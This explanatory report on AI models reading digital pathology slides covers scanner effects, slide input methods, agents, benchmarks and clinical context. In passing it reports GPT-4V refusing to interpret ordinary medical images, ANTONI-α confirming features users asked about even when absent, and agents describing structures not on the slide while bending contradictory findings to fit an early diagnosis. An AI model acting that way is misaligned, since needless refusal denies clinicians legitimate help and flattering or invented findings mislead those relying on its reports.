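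In these studies, pathology models or programs built on them answered fixed questions. The results show that the effect Leman described is common, but they can't show how often it would occur when a model has to name any disease in any organ.

### Why approval for human readers is not enough

Pathologists diagnose about as well from scans as from glass slides. In the largest American trial, reported in *Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology* (Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), 16 pathologists read 1,992 cases both ways. Their diagnoses differed from the original in a way that could affect the patient in 4.9% of readings on screen and 4.6% under the microscope. The much smaller Ugandan breast study supports the same conclusion.

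A laboratory still has to show that its own equipment works. The College of American Pathologists, the main professional body for the field in the United States, advises in its guideline, updated in 2022, that a laboratory select at least 60 cases for each intended use, such as ordinary stained sections. A pathologist diagnoses each case from glass and from the scan, at least two weeks apart to limit the influence of memory. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should look for the cause and try to correct it.

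This procedure tests a scanner, a screen and a doctor together, and the doctor compensates for most of the scanner's peculiarities. An AI model works directly from the pixel values in the file. Two scanners can both pass with 59 matching diagnoses out of 60 and still produce colours different enough to move a model's score across a cut-off. A model also cannot examine the glass, so the guideline's central comparison is impossible for it. The nearest equivalent is to compare the model's answers on scans of the same slide from different devices.

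### Counting the slides whose answers change

Reporting an average for each scanner does not solve the problem, because the averages can be equal even when the scanner makes a difference. Suppose a study runs 100 slides through three scanners and the model agrees with the pathologist on 43 slides each time. The situations in this table, among others, would all give that result.

| Situation | Agreement on all three scanners | Agreement on one or two | No agreement on any |
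|---|---|---|---|
| The same 43 slides match each time | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 30 slides always match, and each scanner adds 13 of its own | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| The matching slides differ as much as possible | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last row is possible because three sets of 43 matches make 129, enough to give every slide one match and a second match to 29 of them. For every slide in the study, whether the model was right would then depend on the scanner, even though the average stayed at 43%.

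Even in the first row, some diagnoses could change between scanners. On the 57 slides that never match, the model might diagnose lymphoma from one scan and melanoma from the next, and both would count as disagreements. A study should report how many slides got a different diagnosis on a different scanner, as well as the agreement for each device. The protocol for a prostate system, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, commits its team to publishing the percentage of slides with different answers for each pair of scanners. It covers one set of 287 slides scanned on five devices and another of 503 slides scanned on two.

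It also helps to report the result for the worst pair of scanners, since the average is of little use to a hospital that owns those two. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five devices and had a model outline the cancer in 480 small regions. They scored the overlap between outlines of the same region on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The average over all ten pairs of scanners was 84.9, but the worst pair reached only 75.6.

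Researchers also need to say what they did with failed scans. *Mind the Gap* excluded six specimens because at least one scan of each had serious faults, leaving 44. This allows a clean comparison of working scanners but leaves out some of the scanning problems a hospital would face.

### Remedies and how well they work

The oldest remedy is colour correction, in which software estimates the shades of the two dyes in a scan and adjusts them to match a reference image. This needs little computing and no change to the model, but it does little about focus, fine detail or compression, and it can remove colour differences that matter for the diagnosis. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the PathoROB researchers combined colour correction with a second correction to the model's numbers, and performance still dropped between hospitals.

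Other methods correct only the numbers. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) estimates a scanner's influence on one area of a slide from other areas of the same slide. This reduced the distance between the numbers for the same tissue on different scanners by 16% to 39%, but closer numbers do not guarantee fewer changed diagnoses.

Models do better when trained on more varied images. Ryu and colleagues randomly altered the colours and textures of their training images, which raised the average overlap from 84.9 to as much as 88.5. When they also penalised the model during training for giving different answers to the original and altered image, the average rose to 90.3 and the worst pair to 85.4. Too large a penalty made the results worse, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving the same useless answer every time.

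Real slides from other sources also help. Chai and colleagues added 121 slides, nearly all stained at other hospitals, to a training set of 835. Accuracy on outside slides rose clearly for four of the seven models, but not significantly for the other three. Carloni and colleagues trained an extra component on 54 specimens scanned on several devices, so that scans of the same specimen would get similar numbers. The spread between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the model. Using more makes of scanner helped, up to about five, but adding a second device from the same manufacturer helped little.

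Two recent projects adjusted the pathology models themselves. Filiot and colleagues raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method with public code, trained on PLISM. In one of its tests, seven models had to pick out the matching piece of tissue from 256 candidates on another scanner. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time before the adjustment and over 99% afterwards, even with scanners left out of the training. The training included the same pieces of tissue, which made the test easier. For several of the models, the adjustment also made the stated probabilities less reliable on other tasks, which is a drawback because shifting probabilities were the main problem in the Stockholm study.

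A laboratory that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't retrain it in these ways. It can still scan a set of its own slides on each scanner it intends to use, count how often the model's answers change, and restrict the model to scanners on which it performs well. If the model produces a score, the laboratory can set a separate cut-off for each scanner. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that a fixed cut-off detects a different share of the target cells when the scanner changes. Testing doesn't make the model more robust, but it reveals the problem before it affects patients. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after replacing a scanner or updating its software.

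Any such test of a general-purpose model also needs to run the model more than once on the same file, because these models usually generate text partly at random and can give two different diagnoses for one image. Suppose the model changes its diagnosis on 12 of 100 slides when it receives the same files twice, and on 20 when the second set of files comes from another scanner. Then only about eight of the 20 changes are due to the scanner. RT mentions no repeated runs at Hemotest, so some of the changed answers Leman described might have appeared even with a single scanner.

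## Choosing a model and getting it to read a slide

Once the slides are image files, researchers have to choose an AI model and a way to show it images far larger than it can accept. RT's article does not describe either choice, though both can make a large difference. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 at naming a cancer from 15.1% to 43.9% by changing only how they presented the slides (*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, 2026).

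### Why a slide does not fit

In that study, GPT-5 accepted at most 50 images per request and shrank any image larger than 1,024 pixels on a side. A scan of tissue 15 millimetres square measures about 63,000 pixels on each side, enough to fill about 3,800 images at that maximum size. One request could therefore hold little more than 1% of the scan at full detail.

Lower magnification makes the image smaller but loses detail. A pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres of tissue at 40×, 0.5 at 20×, 1 at 10× and 2 at 5×. Even at 20×, *LanGuSTE* (2025), a study of how to select parts of a slide, lists an average of 7,700 patches, each 256 pixels wide, per breast cancer slide.

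A language model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. Tokens are the small units in which it receives text and images. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model that Google released in January 2026, uses 256 tokens for every patch of 896 by 896 pixels. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers set a limit of 126 patches per slide. At 5×, about 70 patches would cover the whole 15-millimetre piece of tissue. At 20×, all 126 would cover only a ninth of it.

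Researchers get round these limits in four main ways:

- They can shrink the whole slide to one small overview. If 63,000 pixels become 1,024, each pixel covers about 15 micrometres, more than the width of a typical cell nucleus. The shape of the tissue is still visible, but individual cells are not.
- They can cut out a sample of patches at higher magnification. These show the cells, but only in a few places. If a cancer takes up 2% of the tissue, 30 small patches placed at random will all miss it about 55% of the time.
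- They can run every patch through an encoder, a program that turns images into lists of numbers, and give the language model a summary.
- They can let the model act as an agent, which starts from an overview and requests enlargements of the areas it selects.

### One slide through an encoder

Moonemans, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots*, published every stage of ANTONI-α, a model that answers questions about whole slides. A scan of a skin sample would pass through it as follows:

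1. Software separates the tissue from the empty glass. The team made this step more sensitive than its default setting, which had missed tissue on several slides.
2. The software divides the tissue into tiles at 20×.
3. Virchow, a model trained on tissue images, turns each tile into a list of numbers.
4. A second pathology model, PRISM, combines the lists from all the tiles into 513 lists that describe the slide as a whole.
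5. A small connecting network compresses the 513 lists into 256 tokens.
6. A version of MedGemma receives those tokens together with the user's question and writes the answer.

PRISM reduces the entire slide to a summary of 256 tokens, the same number that MedGemma 1.5 uses for a single patch. The summary can cover all the tissue, but PRISM produces it before the user asks a question. If the user asks about a few cells at the edge of the sample and the summary omits them, the language model cannot go back to the slide.

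Training can cause errors too. The team used another language model to turn pathology reports into more than 1.1 million questions and answers. Some reports described other slides or special stains from the same patient, so ANTONI-α learned to connect ordinary images with findings they do not show. It also tended to confirm that a feature was present when a user asked about it, even if it was absent.

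The team tested ANTONI-α on 317 cases from the same collection as its training slides, most of them skin, breast or colon. When it had to choose between three possible diagnoses, it was right in 68% of cases, compared with 45% for the larger of two MedGemma models from 2025 and 27% for guessing. Its score for naming the organ, which gave partial credit for related tissues, was 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for the better of the MedGemma models.

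Much of that gap probably comes from the input. The older MedGemma models could not read whole slides, so they received one overview image 892 pixels wide. In a case of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, MedGemma repeatedly wrote that it could not make out the cells.

ANTONI-α was worse at detecting tumours than its F1 score of 81% suggests. A program that answered "tumour" every time would have scored slightly higher, because 218 of the 317 samples contained a tumour. The published percentages imply that ANTONI-α detected a tumour in 199 of those 218 samples, but also reported one in 74 of the 99 samples that had none.

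### The same slide through an agent

*Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIANT, a program that lets a general-purpose model move around a slide without extra training. The model first receives a question and an overview about 1,000 pixels long, with guide lines that mark positions on the slide. It writes its reasoning and the coordinates of a rectangle to enlarge. GIANT cuts that rectangle out of the original scan and returns it, again at about 1,000 pixels, so a smaller rectangle appears at higher magnification. The model keeps all the earlier images and notes while it selects the next area. It has to answer after at most 19 enlargements.

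With the skin sample, the model might enlarge a dark area below the surface, then a cluster of cells within it, and then the edge of the cluster to check whether the cells are invading the surrounding tissue. Unlike the encoder, it can look for details that matter to the question. But areas it never enlarges appear only in the overview, and an initial misreading can affect every later choice.

A pathologist who reviewed 28 GIANT runs found that the model would settle on a diagnosis early and reinterpret contradictory findings to fit it. It also described skin structures such as hair follicles where there were none and diagnosed skin cancers too readily.

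Selecting the areas helped GPT-5, which named the right cancer in 32.3% of cases when it selected them itself and 26.5% when GIANT gave it random ones. Another pathologist compared the two sets of areas in 50 cases without knowing which ones GPT-5 had selected. The pathologist preferred GPT-5's areas in 24 cases and the random ones in seven, and found them equally useful in 19.

Giving the agent a pathology model as a tool had mixed results. Buckley and colleagues let GPT-5 send an image and several possible diagnoses to CONCH, a model that scores how well a text fits a tissue image. GPT-5's score for naming organs rose from 54.1% to 63.7%, but its score for cancers fell from 32.3% to 18.6%. GPT-5 sometimes proposed only wrong diagnoses and then treated CONCH's scores as support for one of them.

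Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists* describes a study, published in Nature in July 2026, in which researchers taught an AI system to navigate slides by training it on how experts pan and zoom. Co-author Zhi Huang compared the process to a search-and-rescue helicopter crew scanning the landscape before flying in closer.

The animal study, *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, shows how badly an untrained agent can do. ChatGPT 5.0 diagnosed two of 35 cases correctly (5.7%) from the slide alone. Surfer, an agent from the company H that the researchers also tested in 2025, got only one right. The cases came from a teaching collection and had characteristic appearances, which should have made them easier than routine work. ChatGPT recognised the organ in 28.6% of cases, compared with 91.5% for a pathologist.

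The agents could operate the slide viewer but often failed to open the most relevant parts of the slide. ChatGPT's descriptions of individual features, such as the shape of the nuclei, were wrong in 336 of 455 instances. Neither agent declined to answer. They tended to name a tumour that was common in that species and organ instead of the one on the slide.

The researchers then replaced the image with a pathologist's written description, and both agents reached 68.6%. The description contained everything needed for the diagnosis, so the pathologist had already done much of the diagnostic work. Still, the result suggests that the agents had more trouble finding and recognising features on the slide than interpreting them.

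### Three kinds of model

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini can attempt almost any question about any organ and explain their answers in ordinary language. Weihrauch and colleagues suspect that the pathology images in the models' training data came mostly from textbooks and journals, which tend to show tissue at a broader scale than a small, magnified patch. When these models fail, they often give a fluent answer that fits the question but doesn't match what is on the slide.

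Pathology models often learn from reports as well as tissue images. Some can hold a conversation, while others only produce numbers or choose from a list. They can do much worse when a task differs from their training. SlideChat, for example, correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions generated by the same automatic process as its training questions. When choosing from a list of 30 cancers, it scored 3.3%, no better than guessing.

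Single-task tools learn from slides labelled for one purpose, as the HER2 software and Lunit's mutation predictor did. They return a score, a grade or a probability. Their errors are usually missed cases and false alarms near a cut-off, and changing the scanner can cause more. They also don't report anything they weren't built to detect. A tool for finding prostate cancer might correctly report no cancer in a biopsy but not mention that it contains an infection. The hospital trials of AI in pathology have mostly involved tools of this kind.

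### GPT-5's results with different inputs

Buckley and colleagues created the benchmark MultiPathQA to compare models and methods. It has 934 questions about 868 slides. The tasks are naming an organ from 20 options, naming a cancer from 30, grading prostate cancer, and answering two sets of questions about details of a slide. For the first three tasks, they calculated the accuracy for each category and averaged the results, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

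Many earlier studies had given general-purpose models either an overview of the slide or 30 random patches 224 pixels wide. When given patches, the model diagnosed each one separately, and its most frequent answer became the final diagnosis. Weihrauch and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, tested 72 combinations of patch size, number, magnification and method. Part of their improvement came from giving GPT-5 all the patches together so it could compare them. The table combines results from both studies, published between 2025 and June 2026.

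| Model and input | Cancer, 30 options | Organ, 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, question without an image | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, one overview | 9.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5, 30 small patches judged separately | 15.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5, 30 small patches together | 23.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5, agent using GIANT | 32.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5, 20 larger patches together | 39.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 20 larger patches together | 63.0% | 75.5% |
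| SlideChat, encoded slide | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| TITAN, encoded slide | 88.8% | 93.4% |

The larger patches were 896 pixels wide at 10×. Twenty of them cover about 16 square millimetres, roughly 43 times as much tissue as 30 of the small ones. Patch size and magnification still mattered after the team accounted for the amount of tissue, so the extra tissue did not explain the whole improvement.

Weihrauch and colleagues argue that the usual ways of presenting slides understate what general-purpose models can do, and the table supports them. The table also shows that an agent is not always necessary, since GPT-5 did better with larger random patches than with GIANT. GPT-5's highest scores, 43.9% for cancers and 71.6% for organs, came from different settings. The team chose those settings using the same questions used for scoring, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

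A fairer test used 185 slides, covering 12 types of cancer, that had not been used to choose the settings. With larger patches, GPT-5 improved only from 32.7% to 36.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 32.5% to 55.9%. The benefit depends heavily on the model, so researchers would have to find suitable settings for each one.

TITAN, a pathology model that assigns slides to categories, remained far ahead on the list of 30 cancers. Its organ score is less informative because its training included slides from the same collection. TITAN answered detailed questions poorly, scoring 43.8% on 128 multiple-choice questions written by pathologists, compared with 57.0% for GPT-5 with GIANT.

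A model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the wording, so its score should be compared with its score without the image. On the automatically written questions, GPT-5 scored 54.0% without an image, 54.0% with an overview of the slide, and 51.5% with small patches, so the usual ways of showing it the slide did not help.

### Models that write the report

Writing a diagnosis is harder than choosing one from a list, and it is closer to what Hemotest seems to have asked for. The largest recent comparison is REG 2025, a competition described by Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*. The organisers collected 10,494 slides with reports from five institutions in South Korea, Japan, India, Turkey and Germany. The slides covered the breast, bladder, cervix, bowel, lung, prostate and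 stomach.

The organisers rewrote all the reports in one format and removed information that nobody could see in the image. They also left out poor scans and doubtful diagnoses, which reduced the collection by 15.4%. Teams trained their models on 8,494 pairs and then wrote reports for 2,000 other slides, in two rounds of 1,000. Half of the second round came from the German hospital, which had supplied no training slides.

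Twenty-four teams submitted results. The organisers scored each report from 0 to 1 by combining measures of its similarity to the reference report in wording, keywords and meaning. The winning team, ICGI, scored 0.84 overall, while the average was 0.59 in the first round and 0.65 in the second. These scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. For example, four teams' models reported no tumour in a prostate biopsy that contained cancer and still scored about 0.4 for it.

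The same biopsy shows a common error. Three models identified the cancer and its grade correctly and scored about 0.97, but they estimated that it took up 15%, 50% and 90% of the sample, when the correct figure was 5%. Models also exaggerated the severity of borderline disease, for example by reporting atypical breast cells as DCIS. They often turned a cautious diagnosis, such as a tumour that probably belongs to a certain type, into a definite one. This may happen more often in practice than in the competition, because the organisers had removed the most uncertain cases.

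The leading teams used encoders and broke the report into parts such as organ and diagnosis. This made the reports more accurate, but an early error could affect the rest of the report. One model first chose the organ and then looked for a diagnosis within it. Given a breast lymphoma, it chose the wrong organ and reported "prostate lymphoma".

Google's results show how much the test collection matters. Sellergren and colleagues trained MedGemma 1.5 on about 336,000 slides paired with diagnoses and tested it on 9,614 others from the same internal collection. Each slide came with a label such as "colon biopsy". They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 2.2 for its predecessor and 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

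MedGemma 1.5 had learned that collection's usual phrasing, so the gap reflects writing style as well as diagnostic ability. It scored only 6.2% on MultiPathQA's 30 cancers. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, present the model as a starting point for developers and warn against using its output directly for diagnosis.

PolyPath, an earlier Google system, scored 49.8 on the same test, almost exactly matching MedGemma 1.5. It is an adapted version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which can process a million tokens at once. Yang, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPath*, gave it up to 40,000 patches from several slides of the same case, so it did not have to rely on a small sample. Pathologists judged its diagnosis as good as or better than the original report in 68% of cases with several slides, up to five. Results were worse for cases with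 six or more. Expert judgement is stronger evidence than a match in wording, but the pathologists were still comparing PolyPath's diagnosis with one original report, not with a confirmed diagnosis.

### AI copilots and 31 pathologists

A copilot is an AI assistant that a doctor can question about an image. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) compared three copilots with 31 pathologists from ten countries. Two of the copilots, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were general-purpose models from 2025, and the third, PathChat+, specialises in pathology. The 300 cases came from six countries and covered 130 diagnoses. All three models answered questions about every case. For 115 of them, one specialist in the relevant field and three trainees did the same.

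The six tasks were recognising the organ, deciding whether there was a tumour, judging whether it was benign or malignant, naming the disease, and answering two kinds of question specific to the case. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the specialists and PathChat+ on four tasks, Gemini on two and GPT-5 on one. This does not prove that the models were as good as the specialists, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only 115 cases and one specialist per case.

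The models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5 classified 33.5% of malignant tumours as benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini and 10.8% for PathChat+. Gemini made the opposite error most often, classifying 19.6% of benign tumours as malignant. PathChat+ never used the categories "in situ" and "uncertain", so it misclassified all ten tumours that belonged in them. None of the models matched the specialists on rare cancers.

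PathChat+ came closest to the specialists in naming the disease, but the test was easier than ordinary work in two ways. Pathologists who already knew the diagnosis had selected the important areas of each slide, so the models did not have to find them. The organisers also included only cases that a pathologist could diagnose from standard stains. For every task after the first, the models were given the tissue type. Three of the paper's authors helped develop PathChat.

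Anyone can add a newer model to the test by submitting its responses to Grand Challenge's *Digital Pathology AI Copilot Benchmark (DALPHIN)*. The benchmark provides the images and 1,757 questions but hides the answers so that developers cannot train on them.

Published slide tests lag behind the strongest models of late 2026. The newest general-purpose models with detailed results appear to be Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which Weihrauch and colleagues tested. micro1's *realm pathology report* covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the company gave the models written pathology reports instead of slides. The most common penalty was for conclusions that the written report did not support. GPT-6 Astra incurred a penalty in 8.2% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 29.8%. Newer models can still draw unsupported conclusions when they have the findings in writing, but these figures do not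 measure how well the models read tissue.

### What could explain 8%

A poor choice of input could explain Hemotest's figure of 8% from images alone. GPT-5 scored 9.2% with an overview, even though it could choose from a list of 30 cancers, and ChatGPT's agent diagnosed only 5.7% of the animal cases. If Hemotest's researchers uploaded shrunken scans to a general-purpose chatbot, presenting the same slides differently might have raised the figure considerably.

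The researchers may instead have given good patches to a weak or outdated model, or used a pathology model on organs missing from its training data. They may also have selected the best areas of each slide themselves, in which case 8% would be evidence of a more serious weakness in the model. They tested two models, so one may have done much better than the other.

Without the models' names and a description of the input, the 8% applies only to those models as Hemotest used them. It is not an estimate of what AI in general can diagnose from a slide. To make it interpretable, Hemotest would need to publish the following:

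- the name and version of each model and the dates of the tests
- the size, number and magnification of the images, and who or what selected them
- whether the model saw the images together or one at a time
- the exact instructions, including any list of possible diagnoses
- the number of failed or refused requests and how the researchers counted them

The last item matters because, in the GPT-5 tests, a content filter blocked a small number of medical images. Weihrauch and colleagues removed those cases from their analysis. If Hemotest had counted such cases as wrong answers, agreement would have been lower for a reason unrelated to diagnosis.

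## Deciding what to tell the model: image, organ or clinical data

Researchers also have to decide what to give the model along with the image. At Hemotest, agreement with the pathologist rose from 8% to 30% and then 43% as the researchers added information. Other studies have found similar gains in AI models and pathologists. But several studies from 2026 show that a model can get most of its score from the accompanying text, so a rise like Hemotest's does not necessarily mean the model read the tissue better.

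### What each level tests

Given only the image, a model has to identify the organ and then the disease. Laboratories rarely ask pathologists to do this, but it is a useful test of recognition because the model has no other information.

Naming the organ removes the first part of the task, which is recognising it. This adds little for someone who can already see that a sample is bowel. The pathologist in the animal study gained only about three points from being told the organ and the animal's basic details. Hemotest's gain of 22 percentage points suggests that its models often failed to recognise the organ. However, if the researchers counted the right organ with the wrong disease as partial agreement, naming the organ would have raised the score automatically.

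Giving the model clinical data makes the test more like a pathologist's ordinary work. *Skin biopsy in the diagnosis of inflammatory skin*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, calls it a common misconception that a pathologist can read a skin biopsy without background information, the way a machine measures sodium in blood. But the quality of that information varies. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* asks doctors not to write "lesion" or "recent changes" without giving a number, size or date. A study that supplies "clinical data" may therefore give the model a full history for one patient and a single word for another.

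### How context changes an answer

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an image with other information. For two possible diagnoses, A and B, it says:

odds of A after new evidence = odds of A before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

Naming the organ and then adding the patient's history can each change which diagnosis is more likely, even with the same image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diagnoses A and B are equally likely at first, and the image fits A three times as well as B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the probability of A is 75%. The researchers then name the organ, where B is nine times as common as A. The odds become 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, and the probability of A falls to 25%. They then add a history that is six times as likely with A as with B. The odds become 1/3 × 6, or 2 to 1, and the probability of A rises to 67%.

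The same arithmetic can lead to a wrong diagnosis if the history is wrong. Suppose the patient has B, but someone attaches another patient's form containing that history. Before reading the form, the model correctly favored B, with a probability of 75%. Afterwards it gives B only 33% and answers A.

The effect of the context depends on how much information the model gets from the image. In this table, the organ and history stay the same, but the images differ in how informative they are.

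| Image evidence for A over B | Image alone | With the organ | With the organ and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 300 to 1 | 99.7% | 97% | 99.5% |

When the image is decisive, the organ and clinical history hardly matter. In the top row, the model gets nothing useful from the slide, either because the two diseases look alike or because it cannot interpret the tissue. Its answer still depends on the organ and history, and over many patients it would often be right.

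The rule also assumes that each new fact adds new information. Clinical data often partly repeats what the organ already indicates, so a model that gave both full weight would become too confident.

### PathChat with and without a patient history

An early experiment of this kind tested PathChat, a forerunner of the PathChat+ copilot. For *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (2024), Lu, Chen and colleagues wrote 105 multiple-choice questions covering 54 diagnoses. For each question, a pathologist selected one informative area of a slide. The models answered once from the image alone and once with a short summary of the patient's age, sex, symptoms and, where relevant, radiology findings. PathChat answered 82 questions (78.1%) correctly without the summary and 94 (89.5%) with it. LLaVA 1.5, a general-purpose model, improved from 25.7% to 50.5%.

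OpenAI's GPT-4V appeared to gain even more from the summary, rising from 25.0% to 63.5% on the 52 questions that used public slides. But it often refused to interpret medical images, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. It answered only 28 questions without the summary and 47 with it. On the questions it answered, its accuracy was 46.4% without the summary and 70.2% with it, according to the supplement to *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from fewer refusals. The same could have happened at Hemotest if its models refused more often when given only an image.

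PathChat's 78.1% is not really comparable with Hemotest's result from images alone. Each PathChat question offered ten diagnoses from one organ system, so a brain image came with ten brain diseases. The choices showed roughly where the tissue came from before the models received any clinical data. PathChat's 11-point gain from clinical data is more comparable to Hemotest's second step, from organ to clinical data, which added 13 points.

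The summaries were also more helpful than many real referral forms, which can be blank, vague or wrong. A pathologist wrote each summary after seeing the correct diagnosis, so it described a patient who fitted that diagnosis.

Lu and colleagues did test PathChat with the summary alone. Its accuracy was substantially lower without the tissue image, which is good evidence that it was using the image.

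### How clinical data affects pathologists

Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues (2009), in *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, gave ten pathologists slides of 99 suspicious moles and melanomas. The pathologists diagnosed each lesion five times, receiving more information at each step:

1. the slide alone
2. the patient's age and sex and the lesion's place on the body
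3. the diagnosis that two dermatologists had suspected
4. a photograph of the lesion
5. a magnified photograph of the skin surface

All ten pathologists agreed on 36 lesions at the first step and 51 at the last. "Unknown" answers fell from 32 to one. Most of the benefit came from the simplest facts. Of the 87 changes of diagnosis, 49 came after the pathologists learned the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Learning the dermatologists' suspicion changed only eight of 990 readings. The pathologists were evidently not just copying the referral, although they had already committed to a diagnosis twice by then.

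The study had no independent way to establish which diagnoses were right, so greater agreement among ten people who read the same history could mean that it helped them or that it biased them all toward the same answer. Ferrara and colleagues respond to the old objection that clinical information can bias a reader by noting that pathologists can examine the slide first and then use the information to interpret what they found. Even with the slide alone, at least seven of the ten agreed on 89 lesions, so the history mattered mainly for a minority of difficult cases.

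Clinical photographs made a larger difference for inflammatory skin diseases, many of which look similar under the microscope. In *Influence of evaluation of clinical pictures on the histopathologic diagnosis* (2010), nine full-time skin pathologists read scans of 100 biopsies before and after seeing photographs of the patients. Their diagnosis matched a reference diagnosis from Graz, Austria, in 332 of 900 readings (37%) before they saw the photographs and 481 (53%) after. For five biopsies, fewer pathologists matched the reference after seeing the photographs.

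According to NEJM Clinician, the pathologists already had the usual information from the request form at the first reading. Specialists with both a scan and a referral therefore scored only 37% on this material, lower than Hemotest's 43%. The figures come from different diseases and scoring rules, so they do not show that Hemotest's models were better, only that a low score can reflect the difficulty of the cases.

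More information does not always help. In the bladder study, a clinical history raised agreement between the four veterinary pathologists when they read scans, but not when they read glass slides. *Evaluation of a Probability-Based Predictive Tool on Pathologist Agreement* reports a kappa of 0.37 for the slides both with and without the history.

Radiologists have studied the question for longer. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review, found three studies that measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that readers detect. Clinical information raised it in all three. The largest rise was from 38% to 84%. That study was also the only one of the three in which specificity, the share of normal images that readers correctly call normal, did not improve. A suggestive history may partly work by making readers more willing to report a finding.

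### When the referral contains the answer

A referral can include the doctor's suspected diagnosis. If the form for a skin sample lists "suspected basal cell carcinoma", a model can repeat those words without using the image. If the doctors' suspicions matched the pathologist's diagnosis in 40% of cases, a model that only copied them would score about 40%, close to Hemotest's best result. RT does not mention whether Hemotest's clinical data included a suspected diagnosis.

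Even without that line, a model may be able to guess a common disease from the organ and the patient's age. Such a guess is legitimate. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that pathologists also combine what they see with how common each disease is. It argues that researchers should measure a model's reliance on this knowledge instead of trying to eliminate it.

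Researchers can find out where an answer came from by changing one input at a time:

- They can send the text without the image. The difference between this score and the score with both inputs shows what the image added.
- They can pair the image with another patient's text, preferably from someone with a different disease in the same organ, so that the mismatch is not obvious. A model that relies on the text will tend to give the other patient's diagnosis.
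- They can write deliberately misleading text that suggests a particular wrong diagnosis, then count how often the model abandons a correct answer.
- They can delete only the suspected diagnosis and leave the rest of the referral. If the gain disappears, the model was probably copying.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, combined slides from 1,633 cancer patients with text from their pathology reports to predict survival. Adding the text raised the C-index by 0.016. The C-index measures how well a model predicts which of two patients will live longer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain remained when the researchers removed the cancer's stage from the reports, so the text contained other useful information. Some of that may still have been related to stage, such as the size of the tumour.

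### What happened when researchers ran the controls

The most complete set of controls comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. Half the X-rays were normal, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
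|---|---|---|
| X-ray and the patient's own text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Patient's own text, X-ray with the opposite diagnosis | 82% | 82% |
| X-ray, text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% |

Both models could read the X-rays to some extent, since they scored well above 50% with no text. But when they had text, the X-ray added nothing to their accuracy. Replacing the X-ray with the wrong one barely changed the score, while replacing the text reversed most of their answers. MedGemma 1.5, which was trained on medical material, still fell from 79% to 26% with the opposite text.

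These results may exaggerate the problem for an ordinary referral. The paper describes the text as a report of the radiologist's findings in one place and as the patient's history in another. If the text contained the findings, it effectively gave the model the answer, and following it was reasonable until the researchers swapped it. A pathology referral usually contains weaker evidence.

Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five irrelevant reports, such as a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell slightly, from 86% to 84%, but MedGemma 1.5's dropped from 85% to 71%. Pasting a patient's whole record into the request can therefore make a weaker model less accurate.

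Tests on tissue images have found a similar dependence on text. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* reports that SlideChat answered 74.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. Giving it the wrong slide made no measurable difference. SlideChat's underlying language model scored 43.5% without the slide, little more than the 40.7% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer letter. SlideChat had apparently learned patterns in the questions during training. This probably also explains why it did well on questions like those in its training but no better than chance on the list of 30 cancers.

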